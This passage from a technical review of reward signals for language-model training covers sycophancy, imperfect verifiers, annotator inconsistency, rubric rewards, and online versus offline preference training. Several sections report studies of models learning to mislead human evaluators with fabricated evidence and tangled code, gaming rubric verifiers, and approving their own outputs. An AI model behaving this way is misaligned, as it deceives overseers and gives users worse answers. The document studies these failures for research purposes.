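The share of answers that endorse a mistaken user rises if those answers have the higher average reward, however small the difference. For example, suppose the model endorses a mistaken user in 30% of its answers, and labelers prefer the endorsing answer 62% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 points. If the gap is the same for every pair, the optimal model endorses the user 41% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

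Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. They derive the policy that achieves this while staying as close as possible to the one ordinary training produces. The correction requires a way to detect agreement, so it helps only with a bias the developer has already identified.

A systematic error does less harm if the policy cannot exploit it for reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews training with imperfect automatic checkers, describes programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change, and the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. Wrong reference answers copied from the model's own typical mistakes did more harm, lowering mathematics scores by 1.5 points when they made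 up 10% of the answers and 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

The same review reports that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In the noise experiments, labels still helped when 45% of them were wrong. The tasks and measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a judge also repeats its mistakes on similar answers, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit them.

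### When evaluators become easier to fool

Evaluators can also become less competent during training, because the model's answers change. Wen and colleagues' study is the most direct attempt to measure this with people. For QuALITY, they hired 35 readers through the freelance platform Upwork, mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, after screening out those with poor accuracy. For the programming task, which used problems from the APPS benchmark, they kept 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. These students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

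Alongside the rise in approval described earlier, the evaluators became less accurate.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

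The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares evaluators' judgments of two sets of wrong answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than right. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

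The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's quotations and statistics were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The programs written by the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code ran three to five simple tests of their own. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, as a control, correctness rose and false approvals increased far less.

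### What the critique of that study leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found serious problems in the QuALITY experiments. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. Neither reward model received any part of the story. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, the main thing left to learn was how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

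They then fixed these faults and repeated one of the experiments, which used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from roughly 52% to 50%.

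In a further test, Chandna and colleagues used the new model and prompting but kept the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the original decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or its prompting. The team did not separate the effects of those two.

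Their evidence is limited because they had no human evaluators and could not check whether people would still be misled after the fixes. They reran only one of the three settings, partly because of a small computing budget. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same fault, since it did not see the story either. On APPS, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not rerun that experiment. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

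Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long source against every answer. They added that earlier research on weak supervision had also used judges who could not read the full text, and that common reinforcement learning software truncates inputs too. They maintain that the deception was unintended.

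The reply is a reasonable defence of studying poorly informed judges, but it doesn't fully fit this experiment. The human evaluators had the passage, so the reward model was a much less competent judge than the people it stood in for. The judges in the earlier research had other sources of information to make up for the missing text. Cutting the policy's own copy of the story also has nothing to do with how people evaluate answers.

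The human measurements still hold after the critique. People who could see the source approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and their accuracy on the SFT model's answers overstated how well they would judge the trained model's. However, the critique invalidates the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect on QuALITY. It only partly weakens the programming result, because the reward there did not depend on missing text, though truncation may have made the effect larger. The successful rerun suggests that a judge's access to the source matters a great deal, but it restored the story to both the policy and the reward model, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from better judging.

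### Learning from models weaker than the student

Evaluators need not be able to produce good answers, or even see any. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on pairs of answers from smaller models. The answer from the larger of the two smaller models always counted as better, as in Olmo 3's size-based pairs.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average after DPO |
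|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The student improved even when the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11 points lower. In a related experiment on Llama 3 models, as with Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered performance, while DPO raised it.

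A toy experiment illustrates the mechanism. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. A small systematic bias in the labels is dangerous for the same reason.

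The rule of preferring the larger model's response is a fallible evaluator, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 of the student trained on the size rule's labels, but it scored higher on truthfulness, at 62.4 compared with 57.7.

The difference in quality between the two answers mattered more than the labeler. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, performance improved with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse, even though the gap was positive. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the student's own.

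They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Write α₀ for the student and α_c and α_r for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training on enough data helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \, s$$

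where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. The left side is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers and not on how good either of them is, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually small. Language models learn from much of the same text and may well share mistakes, which makes the assumption less safe for them.

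Weak supervision therefore works when its errors are unrelated to the student's. In these experiments, benchmarks had already shown that larger models in a family were better. On tasks where humans cannot judge the answers, a developer would need some other reason to trust that ranking.

### Experts and crowds

Hiring experts changes many individual labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. To avoid breaking ties, Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably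 easier to judge, so the groups likely differ more often across the whole dataset.

The six models nevertheless came out in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order of ten models. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it may pick up differences that averaging removes, but Jha did not train one to test this.

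Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who replaces people with such a judge may move the training signal towards crowd opinion. But MultiPref has no independent measure of quality, so these figures do not show that the experts were right.

Other evidence also measures consistency more often than correctness. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) groups the evaluators of a set of proposed solutions by expertise. Those with expertise in more than one relevant area were much more predictable, and the error that no model of their preferences could remove was less than half that for all evaluators together. But consistent judges can share a mistake. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles.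 Two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet a smaller model trained specifically for the task matched the human judgements better than either.

Gehrmann's survey of the field finds that automatic metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only very high-quality annotation can improve them further. Annotators this good are difficult to find for long answers. A developer with a strong reward model may gain little from many extra crowd labels.

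Whether a crowdworker who disagrees with an expert has made an error depends on what the developer wants from the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, where an error is a label the designers would not have given. They may instead be providing evidence about facts, which calls for expertise, or about what a community believes, which calls for a representative sample. Or they may have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public, and in that role a minority view is not a mistake. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing annotators for each. For instance, doctors might judge a medical answer's accuracy, while a cross-section of patients judges its tone.

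If annotators split evenly on a pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the two answers should get equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that standard reward models instead separate contested pairs about as widely as pairs on which annotators agreed. This held even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of only the majority vote. Fine-tuning then pushes the policy strongly in one direction on questions where people were divided.

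### Judgements that do not stay the same

Comparing groups of annotators assumes that each person has a preference to report. Wu tested this assumption with a method from psychology. Fifty online participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many of them defended the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

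The 91% figure suggests that many of the preferences were weak or quickly forgotten. It is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because annotation platforms don't normally swap people's choices. The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more worrying for training.

Using language models as evaluators does not easily solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine corrected the false claim almost every time, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models needed to see their earlier reasoning to correct the claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time with its reasoning in view and 51.7% of the time without it. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

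In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable ratings in existing data. In PRISM, where people rate conversations with AI, they compared each person's scores for nearly identical exchanges. About 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of pairs with similar meanings differed by that much. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

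The team examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given inconsistent scores to an identical exchange. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave the person no real basis for a preference. Another 32% looked like preferences formed on the spot, based on what the person happened to notice. For example, a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Averaging repeated scores would reduce some of this variation, but most preference datasets don't contain repeated scores. If the wording of a prompt causes the variation, a reward model can learn the effect of the wording.

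In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences between annotators, so a developer could not use a background questionnaire to screen for consistency. Repeating some items would identify inconsistent annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

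## How far outputs can be checked

A program can check some outputs by running them. For example, it can run a sorting function and test whether the list comes out in order. A summary of a medical consultation can't be tested this way, but a doctor can list what it must contain and someone else can check the summary against that list. A short story is harder still to check, because readers may agree that one story is better than another but struggle to explain why.

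Output quality has three levels of checkability: quality that a program can test, quality that written criteria can capture, and quality that people agree on but cannot put into words. Most tasks involve some of each. For example, a function that passes every test may still be hard to maintain.

Checkability is different from evaluator expertise. Once someone has written a unit test, running it takes no expertise. An experienced fiction editor may reliably pick the better of two stories but be unable to give an assistant a rule for doing the same. Applying written criteria still takes competence. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding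 rules did not.

### Programs, written criteria and trained models

Spangher and colleagues estimated how much of people's preferences each level covers. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgements are decisions people had made before the study, such as merging a code change, accepting a paper or upvoting a story. The team turned them into 42 tasks that involve predicting which texts people favored.

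They compared three kinds of predictor. The program-based predictor uses only automatic checks, which range from running a test suite to measuring length. The criteria-based predictor adds a bank of written criteria, and a language model scores each text on each criterion. The full model is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and their outcomes, so it can learn patterns that nobody has put into words. They found criteria with several search methods, some of which involved showing a language model favored and unfavored texts and asking what separates them. One of the best criteria for fiction was "no stumbles read aloud", and one of the best for mathematics was "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions".

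The measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen favored text above an unfavored one. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulable share is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that the criteria-based predictor recovers:

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

The verifiable share uses the same formula, with the program-based AUC in the numerator. Only 28 of the tasks have a full model for comparison, so the shares cover only those tasks. The table shows one task from each field.

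| What people decided | AUC, programs | AUC, with written criteria | AUC, full model | Verifiable share | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 61% | 92% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 40% | 74% |
| Agency replies to comments on US regulations | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 64% | 88% |
| News stories placed on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 60% | 95% |
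| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 52% | 85% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 50% | 58% |
| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% | 57% |

At the field level, written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. Results varied more across individual tasks, where the criteria missed up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics.

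The team was surprised by the results for humor, which had a median articulable share of 85% but a median verifiable share of only 30%. A language model can recognize a misdirection followed by a reveal, but a program mostly can't.

The labels in the mathematics result record which answers people liked, and a proof's appeal may not be fully checkable even when its correctness is. On a question-and-answer site, programs that check correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clear and complete argument reached about 0.65.

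Preferences were also harder to state when more people took part in the decision. Across the 28 tasks, the number of evaluators correlated at 0.46 with the gap between the full model and the criteria. In academia, the criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Two annotators read texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria, and found that many were unusually clear, had a twist or felt new. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

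### How firm the gaps are

A gap might only mean that nobody has thought of the right criteria yet. For story upvotes, Spangher and colleagues increased the number of criteria from 8 to 144, which raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. They estimate that with further searching the AUC would level off at 0.668, far below the full model's. On four other tasks, including which stories BBC readers read most, undiscovered criteria could close the whole gap.

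The full model might instead rely on features unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. The team tested this on 13 tasks by subtracting from the full model's score everything a linear formula could predict from such features. The model still scored 0.737 on story upvotes, but it stayed above the criteria on only three of the 13 tasks, and on one of those the difference was within the noise. The team considers this test too strict, since a longer story can also be a better one. Even so, the evidence for preferences that people share but cannot state is strong for story upvotes and citations and much weaker elsewhere.

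The articulable share also depends on the judge that applies the criteria. On story upvotes, one set of 45 criteria gave an AUC of 0.660 with a 31-billion-parameter judge but only 0.619 with an 8-billion-parameter one, barely above the 0.612 from programs alone. The study didn't include a rubric written by a domain expert, which might recover more.

The full model also doesn't capture everything people respond to. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, while the full model reached 0.777. On some tasks, the full model was still improving with more data, so the true articulable shares may be lower than estimated.

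All these figures concern predicting preferences. Spangher and colleagues did not fine-tune a model to write better code or fiction, so an articulable share of 85% does not mean that training on written criteria would produce 85% of the possible improvement.

### What selecting on written criteria loses

The study tests how well a predictor picks winners. In some tasks, people chose among natural groups of texts, such as the answers to one question. When the full model and the criteria-based predictor disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the predictor. For stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. The full model had the higher hit rate in 13 of 16 tasks.

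A second test used generated text. Three language models wrote 18 candidates per prompt in a range of styles, and the pool also included the answers that people had written. Both predictors then ranked the pool. On average, the full model's top-ranked candidate was around the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking. The top candidate in the criteria-based ranking was only around the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, compared with about the 50th for a random pick.

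Spangher and colleagues attribute the difference to what each predictor captures. The full model captures most of what the criteria measure, so the output it scores highest usually satisfies them too. The criteria-based predictor misses the qualities people like but can't put into words, so its highest-scoring output has them only by chance. Selecting harder on written criteria therefore sacrifices some of these qualities. The team compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

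No person judged the generated texts, and the team left a reinforcement learning run to future work. One of their examples suggests that some of the loss comes from how the criteria are weighted. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor chose a scene with full marks for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria about voice. The full model's choice had the opposite scores. The rubric already included voice, so giving it more weight might have recovered some of the loss.

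### Where programs can check

On tasks where a program can check the output, verifiable rewards have largely replaced preferences as the main way to train reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can score huge numbers of attempts without anyone reading them. The program's scoring also doesn't change when the policy does, whereas Wen and colleagues found that human evaluators became easier to fool.

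Olmo 3's preference pairs improved competition mathematics, though verifiable rewards then added much more to the larger Instruct model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call RLHF ill-suited to rigorous reasoning, which is too strong if applied to preference training in general. In fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked, comparisons can also train qualities that the checks don't cover, such as clarity.

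### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have requirements that people can write down but programs can't test. For these, developers increasingly use rubric-based rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that came out the right way:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

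Here g_k is 1 if the verifier marks criterion k as met and 0 otherwise. Negative weights mark things the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for recommending a particular drug. An answer that advises the call, omits the warning signs and does not recommend the drug scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

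*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a remedy for reward models that learn superficial features of the preferred answers. It reports consistent gains over strong baselines on rubric-graded tasks and on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions beat using either alone.

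Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested a simple checklist reward on exact instruction following, where programs can measure the true result. They converted each prompt into a checklist and rewarded the policy for the fraction of items that a language model marked as met. IFEval scores rose by up to 11.1 points, although the training never used the programs that grade the benchmark. The gain is large for a benchmark on which ordinary DPO had often barely changed scores or lowered them.

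Dash and colleagues also work out when a checklist gives a better signal than one overall verdict. Averaging several judgements cancels some of the verifier's random errors, but it gives partial credit to answers that fail. Suppose a verifier judges each item on a five-item checklist correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, while a single overall verdict wrongly passes 30% of failing answers. A failing answer should get a reward of 0, so the overall verdict's expected squared error is 0.30. The checklist's error is lower, at 0.19, if the answer meets two of the five requirements, but rises to 0.57 if it meets four. Checklists are therefore least reliable on answers that narrowly fail, which capable models often produce.

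The problem gets worse when the policy acts as its own verifier. In one run, the model learned to approve nearly everything it wrote, so its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Preventing this required extra training on labeled judgements and a penalty for approving too often.

### How models game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a rubric reward can rise without the answer improving. The verifier may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. The weak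 verifier had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier had agreed on 92% in each domain.

At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
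| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the apparent progress was false. The verifier made ordinary errors: it accepted answers with only one of two required elements, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted answers that matched the topic but missed the specific point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

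A developer without a panel of better judges can still tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, it stopped improving midway through the run, while the training reward kept rising.

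The second problem is harder to fix. After medical training with the strong verifier, panel judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

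The likely reason is that criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. An expert who can list the facts a good answer should mention still can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric.

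In all four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training. By that standard, the training failed even with an accurate verifier. The judges are language models, so their preferences aren't conclusive. But language models often favor long answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones.

Other researchers have proposed remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects gaming by looking for the point at which a stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. Its remedy, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), is to leave out some randomly chosen criteria at each policy update, so that the rubric keeps changing and is harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. These methods can help with flaws in a rubric, but they can't supply a criterion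 that nobody can write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a further problem, which is that a judge's bias toward verbosity or flattery directly affects the reward, as it would with a reward model trained on comparisons.

### Where comparisons remain

Rubric systems for open-ended tasks still rely heavily on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards correct predictions of which of two answers people preferred. *Open Rubric System* (2026) writes criteria suited to the prompt and uses them to compare answers in pairs rather than score each one separately. In both systems, the written criteria make the judgement more explicit.

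*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also uses pairwise rewards, with no human preference data and no stronger model as teacher. People preferred the trained model's fiction to the base model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the trained model improved by 14.6% and beat every other training method in the comparison, including one with a separate rubric for each prompt. The fiction result is more convincing, because HealthBench is a set of rubrics that mostly reward what a response includes, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw HealthBench scores rise while overall quality fell. But people compared the trained model's fiction only with the base model's, so the preference figure doesn't show whether this method beats a reward model trained on human choices.

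When outputs can't be checked, people's choices are the only training signal that can carry the unstated part of their taste. Ordinary preference labels may capture that part poorly. Spangher and colleagues argue that raters who know they are being observed tend to rely on reasons they can state, and they recommend learning from decisions people make as part of their work. Their full model learned from such decisions, often tens of thousands per task. A few thousand quick judgments from paid annotators may contain much less information about what makes a story good.

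### The divergence between verifiable and open-ended tasks

If the quality of the reward limits what training can achieve, models should improve faster where programs can check their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that progress on these tasks has been rapid. In their own first open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

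The work on rewards offers a plausible mechanism. Yang and colleagues argue that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. The medical answers that grew longer and less accurate fit that description. The rejected papers are weaker evidence for a growing gap because they show that agents fell short at one moment, while a trend requires repeated measurements of both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Research projects are also long, so the agents may have failed because of the number of steps rather than because the results were hard to check.

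Some evidence points the other way, and open-ended tasks are clearly trainable. Preference training raised chat scores in all nine of the open models compared earlier, though a language model did the judging. Human readers judged the fiction gains in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which grew with model size. The gap could still be widening if checkable tasks are improving faster, but there is no common scale for comparing a better short story with ten more points on a mathematics test.

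The two-way division may also be too coarse. In Spangher and colleagues' data, written criteria capture nearly as much of what people value in humor as in code, although programs can check little of humor. Written criteria miss far more of what people value in peer review. If checkability drives the divergence, rubric-based training should therefore make faster progress on jokes than on peer review.

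## When judging an answer is easier than producing it

The generation–verification gap is the amount by which judging an answer is easier than producing it. It differs from checkability. A trivia quiz is checkable, since anyone with an answer key can mark it, but it has almost no gap. Without the key, only a judge who knows the capital of Burkina Faso can assess an answer, and that judge could have given it. Fiction can have a large gap even though it is hard to check, because many readers can pick the better of two stories that they could not have written.

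*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging it. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes a search but checking one does not, as in sudoku. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it. An aesthetic gap is the difference between creating good work and appreciating it.

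To measure the gap, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, have a model f produce many answers and a model g judge them. They keep the answers that g rates highly and compare their quality with that of the whole set:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

J is average true quality, such as the share of correct answers. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and 55% of the answers it approves are correct, its gap is 15 percentage points. The judge can be the model that wrote the answers or a different one. If filtering doesn't improve the answers, training on the judge's scores won't reinforce anything useful.

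### Why train through a reward model at all?

In offline preference training, such as ordinary DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of compared answers. In online training, the policy produces new answers as it learns, and a reward model or another judge scores them. Online training usually works better, which is puzzling when the reward model has learned only from the same fixed comparisons, because its scores can't add any information about people's preferences beyond what those comparisons contain.

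Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the puzzle precise. Any policy π defines a score for an answer, namely its log-probability r_π(x, y) = log π(y | x). Suppose the reward models under consideration express exactly the scores that policies can define in this way. Let r̂ be the reward model that best fits the comparisons. Then, with perfect optimization and no reference model,

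$$\arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi)$$

The left side fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The right side trains it to score well on r̂, with a bonus for entropy H(π), which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The two sides are equal because r̂ must be the log-probability of some policy π̂. The right-hand objective then equals −KL(π ‖ π̂), which is greatest when π = π̂. Swamy and colleagues also prove the version with a reference model, which is the equivalence of RLHF and DPO described earlier.

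Their experiments contradict this prediction. They used human comparisons to train Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer to output a score, and learned from the same data. For online training, they drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries. Online and offline training used the same optimizer and settings and differed only in their training pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training from the SFT model led offline training by 10 to 12 points of win rate, and the lead stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data.

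### Explanations that fall short

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four preference datasets at equal KL distance from the SFT model. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four, with the largest differences in summarization and helpfulness. Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not remove it. Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is important in itself.

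Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help, since their labels come from a reward model that has seen nothing new. They examine several other explanations:

- Online training may keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both methods in their experiments used the same regularization, and earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.
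- Extra samples may make optimization easier, even if they carry no new information. But nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models may make better use of varied data. But online training still improved on offline DPO when every answer in the data came from the SFT model.
- Reward models may generalize better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they also ranked familiar kinds of answers better, and this explanation gives no reason for that.

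These tests weaken each explanation as a full account of the gap, though several of the factors could still contribute to it.

### A simpler thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model, which judges answers, is simpler to learn than a policy, which writes them. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. In summarization, the reward model scores a finished summary, but the policy has to choose each word before the rest is written.

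The mathematics shows what the policy has to represent. In the version without a reference model, the value of choosing word a after the partial answer s is

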